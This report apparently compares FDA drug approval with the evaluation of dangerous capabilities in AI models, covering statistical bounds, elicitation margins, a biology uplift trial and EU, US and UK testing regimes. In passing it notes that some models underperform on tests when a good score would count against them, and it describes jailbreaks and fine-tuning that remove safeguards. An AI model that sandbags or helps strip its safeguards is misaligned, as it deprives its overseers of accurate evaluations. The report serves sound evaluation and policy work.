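In March 2017, FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER tablet no longer outweighed its risks. FDA (2017) asked Endo to remove it that June, the first time the agency had sought to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed, and Pink Sheet's *Opana ER* reports that the company would stop shipping the tablet after 1 September. Under FDA's later guidance, a generic version of an abuse-deterrent opioid must deter abuse by every potential route at least as well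 as the original, according to RAPS's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*.

### What the regulator can demand

US law puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot sell a new drug until FDA approves it. The company must submit full reports of its safety investigations, including unfavourable results. FDA must refuse approval if the tests are inadequate or do not show that the drug is safe for its intended use. The agency can also halt a trial, inspect factories, and compare the company's data with the original records at trial sites.

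These powers let FDA check a company's claims instead of relying on its summary. The 2008 diabetes guidance called for data sets that FDA could use to verify the company's analysis. For Opana ER, FDA statisticians analysed the results of Endo's snorting study themselves, and FDA laboratories ran their own tests on the tablets.

The thresholds in FDA's guidance documents are not legally binding, and companies may propose other methods, but they still have a strong reason to follow the thresholds because FDA can refuse approval. When trials of tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, produced a single Hy's law case, FDA asked for data on many more patients, and the company abandoned the drug.

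FDA can also act after approval, but by then people are already taking the drug. A 2007 law lets it require further safety trials, such as those for diabetes drugs with an upper limit between 1.3 and 1.8. FDA can also withdraw approval, although it took more than five years to seek the removal of Opana ER. Endo applied again in 2016 to advertise the tablet's resistance to snorting, then withdrew the application that August, and FDA cancelled a planned meeting of its advisers. The review continued. Endo later submitted three years of data on the drug's use and abuse, and the advisers met in March 2017. When FDA asked Endo to remove the drug, the agency said it would move to withdraw approval if the company refused.

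## Turning test results into an upper bound on AI capability and harm

When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, regulators can still calculate how common it might be. An AI evaluator whose tests find nothing dangerous can do a similar calculation, but the result may not answer the question behind a release decision. An "upper bound" could limit any of three quantities:

- Success per attempt is how often the model does the dangerous thing when someone tries it the way the evaluator did.
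- Best achievable performance is the highest score a stated actor could get by choosing the prompts, tools and training.
- Harm in the world is the damage that people would suffer because of the release.

Evaluators can use statistics to put an upper bound on the chance of success per attempt, provided later attempts resemble those in the test. To bound the best achievable performance, they also have to argue that the actor couldn't do much better than the evaluators did. To bound harm, they need facts about people, laboratories and defences that they can't get from testing the model.

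### Success per attempt

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 requests at random from the kind she expects users to send, and the model never gives a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers is about 0.1%. If the true rate were that high, a million requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need three million requests without a dangerous answer.

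The requests also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 30 prompts and runs each 100 times, she still has only 30 independent samples of the possible prompts. Even if all 30 fail every time, as many as 10% of other prompts could work reliably. The limits are also weak for long agent tasks, because each run is expensive and evaluators can do only a few. If an agent fails to take over a simulated network in ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 26%.

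None of these limits applies to an adversary who chooses the prompts. Suppose that 10 prompts in a million get a dangerous answer every time. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 97% chance of missing all ten. The evaluator's limit of 0.1% would then be correct for random requests, since the true rate is 0.001%. But an attacker who finds one of the ten prompts will succeed every time they use it.

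### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of queries if she measures how close each came to producing a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both failed once may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones account for much of the risk after release. The method has four steps:

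1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where one query in n scores at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. If we write p as a power of ten, the line means each tenfold increase in queries moves the exponent toward zero by the same proportion. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, from −8 to −6 to −4.5 to about −3.4.

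| Number of queries | Chance that the most effective query works on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |

Many low-risk queries can also add up to a large risk. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

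To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only Claude model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how effective the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the settings they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the most effective query were that accurate.

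The forecasts that missed may have been far off. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

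About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample. The forecasts are therefore useful as estimates but not as 95% upper limits. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate from log-probabilities but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most effective query would work more than half the time. This method is closer to measuring what an evaluator wants to know, but it takes much more computation.

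The forecasting method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if an attacker changes approach after each refusal. An evaluator can instead search for the worst prompt or fine-tune the model, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, or miss behaviour because it tries the wrong kind of attack. Adversarial search is better suited to a determined attacker, and forecasting to accidents among millions of ordinary users. However, the longest forecasts Jones and colleagues could check covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model answers.

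### Best achievable performance and safety margins

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on its capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. Testing the component skills of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve the problem, because a model that narrowly fails at each component might learn enough from material in its prompt to succeed at the whole task.

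Testing cannot establish an upper bound that holds against every possible method. A release decision can use the weaker claim that a specified actor with a specified budget would probably stay below a threshold. To support this claim, the evaluator leaves a safety margin between the test result and the level she considers dangerous. The margin must cover sampling error, better elicitation by others, and improvements to the model or its tools before the next test.

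Suppose the danger level is 50% on a set of 100 tasks, and the model scores 20%. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 27%. The evaluator adds 10 points for better elicitation and 8 for improvements before the next test, which gives 45%, just below the danger level. If she had allowed 16 points for elicitation instead of 10, the total would have been 51%.

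Only the allowance for sampling error comes from a statistical calculation. The others are judgements based on earlier models, whose gains from further work have varied widely. METR's extra work on a GPT-4 agent raised its score by 8 points, whereas a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking benchmark from 5% to 100% with repeated attempts. An allowance of 10 points would have covered the first increase but only a small part of the second.

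Toxicologists avoid some of this difficulty by dividing a dose by a safety factor, normally at least 10. An evaluator could try multiplying a model's time horizon, which is measured in hours, by a similar factor. But in the UK institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase would have used up most of a tenfold safety factor, leaving little margin for gains from better tools or fine-tuning.

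Developers also use a safety margin to decide when a later model will need new protections. They look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect a model to gain before a dangerous one, and plan to act when these appear. Barnett and Thiergart call the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability a safety buffer. They find the idea stated explicitly in Google DeepMind's safety framework and in Anthropic's original one, and implied in OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's.

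The buffer can fail in two ways. The gap may be smaller than the developer expected, so that a model gains the dangerous capability before the next scheduled test. Or the precursor and the dangerous capability may appear together, for example because one improvement in training produced both, or because a better scaffold raised both without any training. A developer can partly check its buffer by looking at whether past models passed the easier tasks before the harder ones, and how long before. Even a consistent record might not hold after training methods change.

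### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability causes harm only if several other things also happen. For deliberate misuse, the expected number of harmful incidents in a year is roughly

N × A × S × M × D

N is the number of people who would try. A is the share of them who get useful help from the model despite its safeguards, S is the share of that group who then have enough skill, M is the share of the skilled group who obtain the materials and equipment, and D is the share of the remaining group whose attempt causes damage. The model's contribution is the product of these five terms minus what the product would be without the model.

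Suppose 200 people try each year, with A at 50%, S at 5%, M at 10% and D at 20%. The expected number of incidents is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If a better model doubles S, the share with enough skill, the expected number doubles to 0.2 a year. Tight control of materials could cancel this increase without any change to the model.

A low limit on any one factor limits the whole product, so a regulator doesn't need precise values for all of them. But each share must be measured among the people who got through the earlier steps. A well-funded group is likely to have both the skill and the materials, so multiplying population averages would badly understate its chances. The expected number of incidents also leaves out severity, and a single attack with a contagious agent could do more damage than thousands of small frauds.

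Tests of the model and its safeguards mainly provide evidence about A. Researchers have to watch people use the model to learn about its effect on skill.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups.

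For eight weeks between June and August 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At that level of confidence, the trial rules out that the models tripled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, but not that they doubled it. The interval also includes the effect the researchers designed the trial to find, which was an increase in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1.

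The trial had too few completions to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If language models made no difference, investigators would need about 45 completions to bring the upper end of the interval below 1.8 and about 224 to bring it below 1.3, the limits FDA once used for diabetes drugs. At a completion rate of 6%, those targets would require roughly 750 and 3,700 participants, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

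Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with language models. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

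Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk. Many participants were not skilled users of language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial provides no evidence on how hard these are to obtain. A group with more time, more training or a fine-tuned model might have done better.

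The result also shows that a high test score doesn't always mean large uplift. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a difficult test of solving practical laboratory problems, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a novice may not notice the error. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

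Language models helped novices much more on tasks that required no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result because answering questions accurately and completing a long experiment are different outcomes. A language model may remove the need for some knowledge while leaving practical skill as the main obstacle.

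Newer evidence suggests the laboratory result is already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so lack of hands-on experience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers held the novices back, repeating the trial with current models could show a larger effect. No published trial appears to have tested this, and better advice might still not help someone who can't carry it out.

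### Drug tests and their AI counterparts

In a thorough QT study, some volunteers take more than the normal dose to represent patients who clear the drug slowly. Similarly, evaluators of an AI model remove its refusals and filters to represent users who get past them. Both tests cover conditions that most people will never encounter. But the drug company can estimate the highest blood level expected in patients and test above it, while a helpful-only model's capabilities don't exceed the released model's by a fixed ratio.

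The token budget is the closest thing to a dose for an AI model. On hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget has added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. But no one knows the largest budget an attacker will use, and a better scaffold can raise the score at the same budget. An evaluator therefore can't claim to have tested a model at ten times the highest dose anyone will use.

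A dose scale can also give false confidence. The drug TGN1412 harmed its first volunteers at a small fraction of the dose that monkeys had tolerated, because the monkeys' cells lacked the relevant receptor. An AI test has the same weakness if it leaves out something the attack requires, such as a search tool, because a larger token budget may never reveal what the model could do with that tool.

Investigators use a known drug to check a QT study. A good counterpart in AI testing is for an evaluator to hide a known ability in a copy of the model and see whether her methods recover it.

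Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards closely resembles laboratory tests that crush and dissolve opioid tablets. In both cases, testers act as adversaries and record how much effort they needed. But a tablet contains a known amount of opioid, so tampering can release at most that amount, and chemists can measure how much of it was released. No one knows a model's total capability, and fine-tuning can add to it.

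Tampering with a model also spreads more easily than tampering with a tablet. Users have to defeat each tablet's protection separately, but one person who strips the safeguards from an open model can post the altered weights for everyone else. For open models, the effort required of the most skilled attacker therefore matters more than that required of an average one. As in the Opana ER case, a safeguard can move people to another route of misuse, so regulators in both fields have to watch what people do after release.

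The comparison is weakest between Hy's law and the early-warning tasks that AI evaluators use. Both look for something milder and more common than the harm. Doctors know why Hy's law cases signal extensive liver damage, and large patient studies have measured how often those cases become severe. No comparable record shows how often a model that passes an early-warning task goes on to enable severe harm, so evaluators can't use a pass rate to estimate the rate of severe harm.

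Hy's law uses cases from a trial to predict severe injury from the same drug in a larger population, while developers often use an early-warning task to predict what a later model, possibly trained differently, will be able to do. Some models have also underperformed on tests when a good score would count against them, whereas being in a trial can't change how a drug behaves.

### The case for approval before release

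Some researchers and policy institutes want to require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing the most capable AI models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a later step, such as release. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. A drug company also has a strong reason to be honest, because its future profits depend on new products that will need the same regulator's approval.

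The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues for applying this approach to AI. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and compared the oversight of general-purpose AI models with the FDA's oversight of its highest-risk medical devices. It found that the AI models were more novel than the devices, at least as complex, and could pose equally severe risks, but that oversight of GPT-4 lagged behind the FDA's in every respect it considered.

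The institute recommended that regulators require approval before a model goes on the market, with outside audits as part of the process and the burden of proof on the developer. It reasoned that regulators should intervene once they can identify a risk but before it spreads. This reasoning applies to a model that thousands of companies will build on, because fixing the model once is easier than fixing every product that uses it.

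The institute also described drawbacks that supporters of approval should take seriously. Clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and similar costs in AI could leave the market to a few large companies. A regulator may also depend on industry for expertise. About a quarter of the members of the FDA's advisory committees had conflicts of interest, and the agency regularly waived the rule that should have excluded them.

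### Doubts about approval

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs and doubt that AI meets them yet. One condition is that a regulator can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients who took it can be combined. After an AI model is approved, fine-tuning or a new scaffold can change what it does, and customers can make some of these changes themselves. Regulators would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own testing.

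Approval could instead cover a configuration, such as a closed model with stated tools, filters and fine-tuning rights. The developer would have to apply again before changing any of these substantially. This would not work for a model with public weights, because the developer can't control later changes. Its test would have to cover those changes from the start, with a larger safety margin.

A second condition is that regulators know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as an example of a risk with established measurements, large samples and decades of knowledge about its consequences. For AI, regulators may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can name, and there may be other harms that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough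 fall in house prices.

Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute (2024) concludes from this problem that the FDA's approach fits particular applications best, because regulators can check whether a product is safe for a stated use. It thinks listing all the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance may be intractable. This is a good argument about harms that depend on the setting, such as bad medical advice, but it is less persuasive for hacking or weapons development, because a criminal or someone who has stolen the weights won't use an approved application. Evaluators have to test the model itself for those capabilities.

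Regulators also have to be able to see what developers are doing and enforce the rules. A failed drug in storage is unlikely to be stolen and used, but an unreleased AI model may be valuable to thieves and dangerous to its developer. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs should require approval too. Such runs could be easier to detect because they use so much computing, but developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Drug regulation offers some reason for optimism about this, since European regulators moved towards stricter American standards over time. It also offers a reason for caution about promises to test later. One study found that five years after a group of drugs won approval in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

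No developer could prove an upper bound that held against every possible method of elicitation, so a rule that required one would amount to a ban. But if the regulator accepted any low score, developers would have little reason to elicit well. A workable rule would have to name the actor, budget and methods that the test must cover, require a stated margin below the threshold, and set a date for retesting. The margin would still rest partly on judgement, but the developer would have to defend it before release.

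Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and from better tests, much as drug regulation developed over most of a century. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval but also lists measures that governments should take first. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is risky because society might not easily recover from the worst harms. The US Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale in 1938, a year after a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people.

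## Access under law and government agreements

The European Commission can demand access to an AI model and fine a developer that refuses, while the US and UK governments test models only when developers agree. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company shows that it is safe, but no authority in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom reviews every advanced AI model in this way.

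| Arrangement | Who gets access | To which version | When | Can the developer refuse? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, testing before release | Outside evaluators appointed by the developer | Whatever gives "adequate" access, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | Before release | Signing the Code is voluntary; signatories have two exceptions | The developer may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
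| EU Code of Practice, monitoring | Outside evaluators chosen under published criteria | The most capable released version and its least restricted counterpart | After release | Only if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one | The developer reassesses the risk; evaluators may publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights | Mainly after release | No, on pain of a fine | The Commission can require changes, withdrawal or recall |
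| US agreements | CAISI | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | Yes | No binding consequence |
| UK arrangements | AISI | Unreleased models, some with safeguards off | Before and after release | Yes | No binding consequence |

### The duty to evaluate in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it can spread widely through the European market. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. The duties took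 effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 55, which contains these duties, does not mention outside evaluators. But the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, treats them as a key part of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The details are in the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

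*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers testing, and Meta did not sign. A developer outside the Code still has to comply with Article 55, and could argue that good internal testing is enough. It would probably have to argue this in detail, because the Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

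### Outside testing under the Code

At a minimum, signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them to include qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. "Independent" means the evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions.

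The outside evaluators must get adequate access, information and time, and a computing budget large enough for long runs and repeats. They must also get engineering support to find software faults and refusals that would artificially lower the score. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. This protects tests that would lose their value if a developer trained a model on them.

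A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk.

This exception saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and light benchmarks can miss abilities that stronger elicitation would find. The developer may also ignore small increases in capability. If each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, these increases could add up to a large one without any outside test. The Code does not clearly rule this out, although the developer must leave a margin for uncertainty and have no other reason to think the risk has grown.

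The second exception applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as an early search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How often developers can use this exception depends partly on how strictly the AI Office defines a qualified evaluator. In July 2026, the office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the experts suggested clarifying the criteria for financial independence.

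Measure 3.5 of the Code separately requires access after release. Developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

A developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who work under Measure 3.5 for what they find, as long as they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing users' data or endangering public safety. It also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Appendix 3.5 sets no similar deadline for tests before release, so an evaluator who finds a problem then may have less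 freedom to tell the public.

### What "appropriate" access means

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires "adequate access to the model", "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains of thought, other technical details and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Appendix 3.5 applies this requirement to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues objected in January 2026 that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice.

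The Code's glossary does define the word. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary also defines "including", which introduces "the minimum required by the term referred to". Readers can combine these definitions in at least two ways:

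- On a strict reading, access to activations, gradients and the other listed items is the minimum for access to be adequate.
- On a looser reading, "as appropriate" lets the developer leave out any item that a particular evaluation does not need.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents these provisions alongside the outside testing of eight developers' models. It introduces the same list with "e.g.", so the items are only examples of adequate access.

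The looser reading seems more natural, because the strict one would make the words "as appropriate" pointless. Even so, it does not leave the choice to the developer, because outside evaluators have to test the model in accordance with all of Appendix 3. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that, at a minimum, must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. Access that doesn't let evaluators do this is inadequate.

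Suppose a developer offers a helpful-only model with the filters off for 20 business days but doesn't allow fine-tuning. This could be adequate if the only relevant attackers are customers who can only write prompts, but it would be inadequate if the scenario includes customers who can fine-tune the model or a thief who has the weights. The disagreement is then about which attackers are relevant, and the developer writes the scenarios.

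The Code is much more specific about who might steal the weights. It defines non-state outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, have major existing cyberattack infrastructure, and start without access to the target. It has no similar description of the people whose elicitation the evaluators must match. Adding one would make it easier to judge whether a given form of access was adequate.

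Charnock and colleagues match their lowest access level, AL1, to best practice. The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best, so little access might qualify if that were all any developer gave outsiders. Under an introductory clause of the Code, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

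Appendix 3.4 of the Code directly names model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, and it covers tests before release. It therefore supports giving evaluators helpful-only models before release without the inference from the monitoring rules that Charnock and colleagues rely on. A developer that had a helpful-only model and withheld it would need to explain why the evaluation did not require it. The Code does not expressly require a developer without such a model to make one, but evaluators might then need the right to fine-tune the model to reach the required standard of elicitation.

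Developers can also cite the Code's instruction to consider the security risks of deeper access. The same sentence includes an instruction to put suitable security measures in place for the evaluations, so it is a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it.

The AI Office has not settled what access outside evaluators should have. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators with staff-like access. One of the workshop's questions is what access "could be appropriate" for them.

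### What a bad result leads to under the Code

The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance, and an outside evaluator cannot veto the release. For the four risks that the Code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation), the developer's criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached.

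Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. In setting it, the developer must consider whether its tests failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, whether the model could improve later, and whether someone could get around the safeguards. Most of these problems also make it hard to use a low test score as an upper bound on capability. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so two developers with the same test result could reach different decisions, and each would have to justify its own.

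If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. The developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The rule covers internal use as well as public release. However, the full assessment is required only before the model goes on the market and when certain later changes occur. Earlier in development, lighter tests that do not meet the standards of Appendix 3 are enough.

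Developers must also send the AI Office a report on the model before it goes on the market. The report must describe the access outside evaluators received and whether their input affected the decision to proceed. It must also include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can therefore see whether a developer gave its evaluators little access or proceeded despite a warning, but the public gets at most a summary.

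### The Commission's own power to evaluate

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act. The AI Office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

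The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state during use. The Commission may request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can have the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

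These powers are enough for a serious worst-case test. With the weights and permission to modify them, the Commission's experts could train away refusals themselves, so a developer could not block the evaluation by saying it had no helpful-only model. They could also examine the model's internal states for sandbagging.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the rules as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the maximum for refusing access as 1% or €7.5 million. But Article 101 of the EU AI Act also applies the 3% limit to failure to provide access. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a developer with something to hide might accept that fine rather than risk a larger one for what the evaluators would find.

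If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. In urgent cases, the July rules also let the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. It can do so only if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

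It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model in its last week of testing is still excluded. The Commission could reply that a finished model awaiting release is no longer a prototype, and its power to keep a model off the market suggests that it expects to act before release in some cases. Until this question is settled, Article 92 is more dependable for examining released models than unreleased ones, so outside evaluators have to rely mainly on the Code for tests before release.

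The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers often. Christoph says the unit responsible for models with systemic risk is small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. He cites the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommends increasing the staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but it may count against the most experienced evaluators, many of whom gained their experience by working with developers.

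### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, European officials depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model that May. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, which the UK's AISI had already tested, but the talks had not reached the stage of discussing possible access. The new powers might not have changed this, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the Commission might first have had to show that the model was on the European market.

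The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

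In October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied about their safety and security measures, but Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for the requests about training data and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many developers had to explain their outside testing. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. The requests are still a useful first step, because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance under Article 92 only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. No Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public by early December 2026.

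### Agreements with the US government

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meta is not among these five companies, although the outlet describes them as every major US frontier developer.

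CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, but the total does not show how many took place before release or how long each lasted. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers also provide versions with reduced safeguards. This matters for worst-case testing because in 2024 the institute had needed jailbreaks to get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals. The versions with reduced safeguards may still refuse some requests, so CAISI may not always get a helpful-only model.

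The new agreements allow tests in classified settings. Government experts can then compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which a nonprofit could not do. But the public may learn little about the results, and outside researchers cannot check them.

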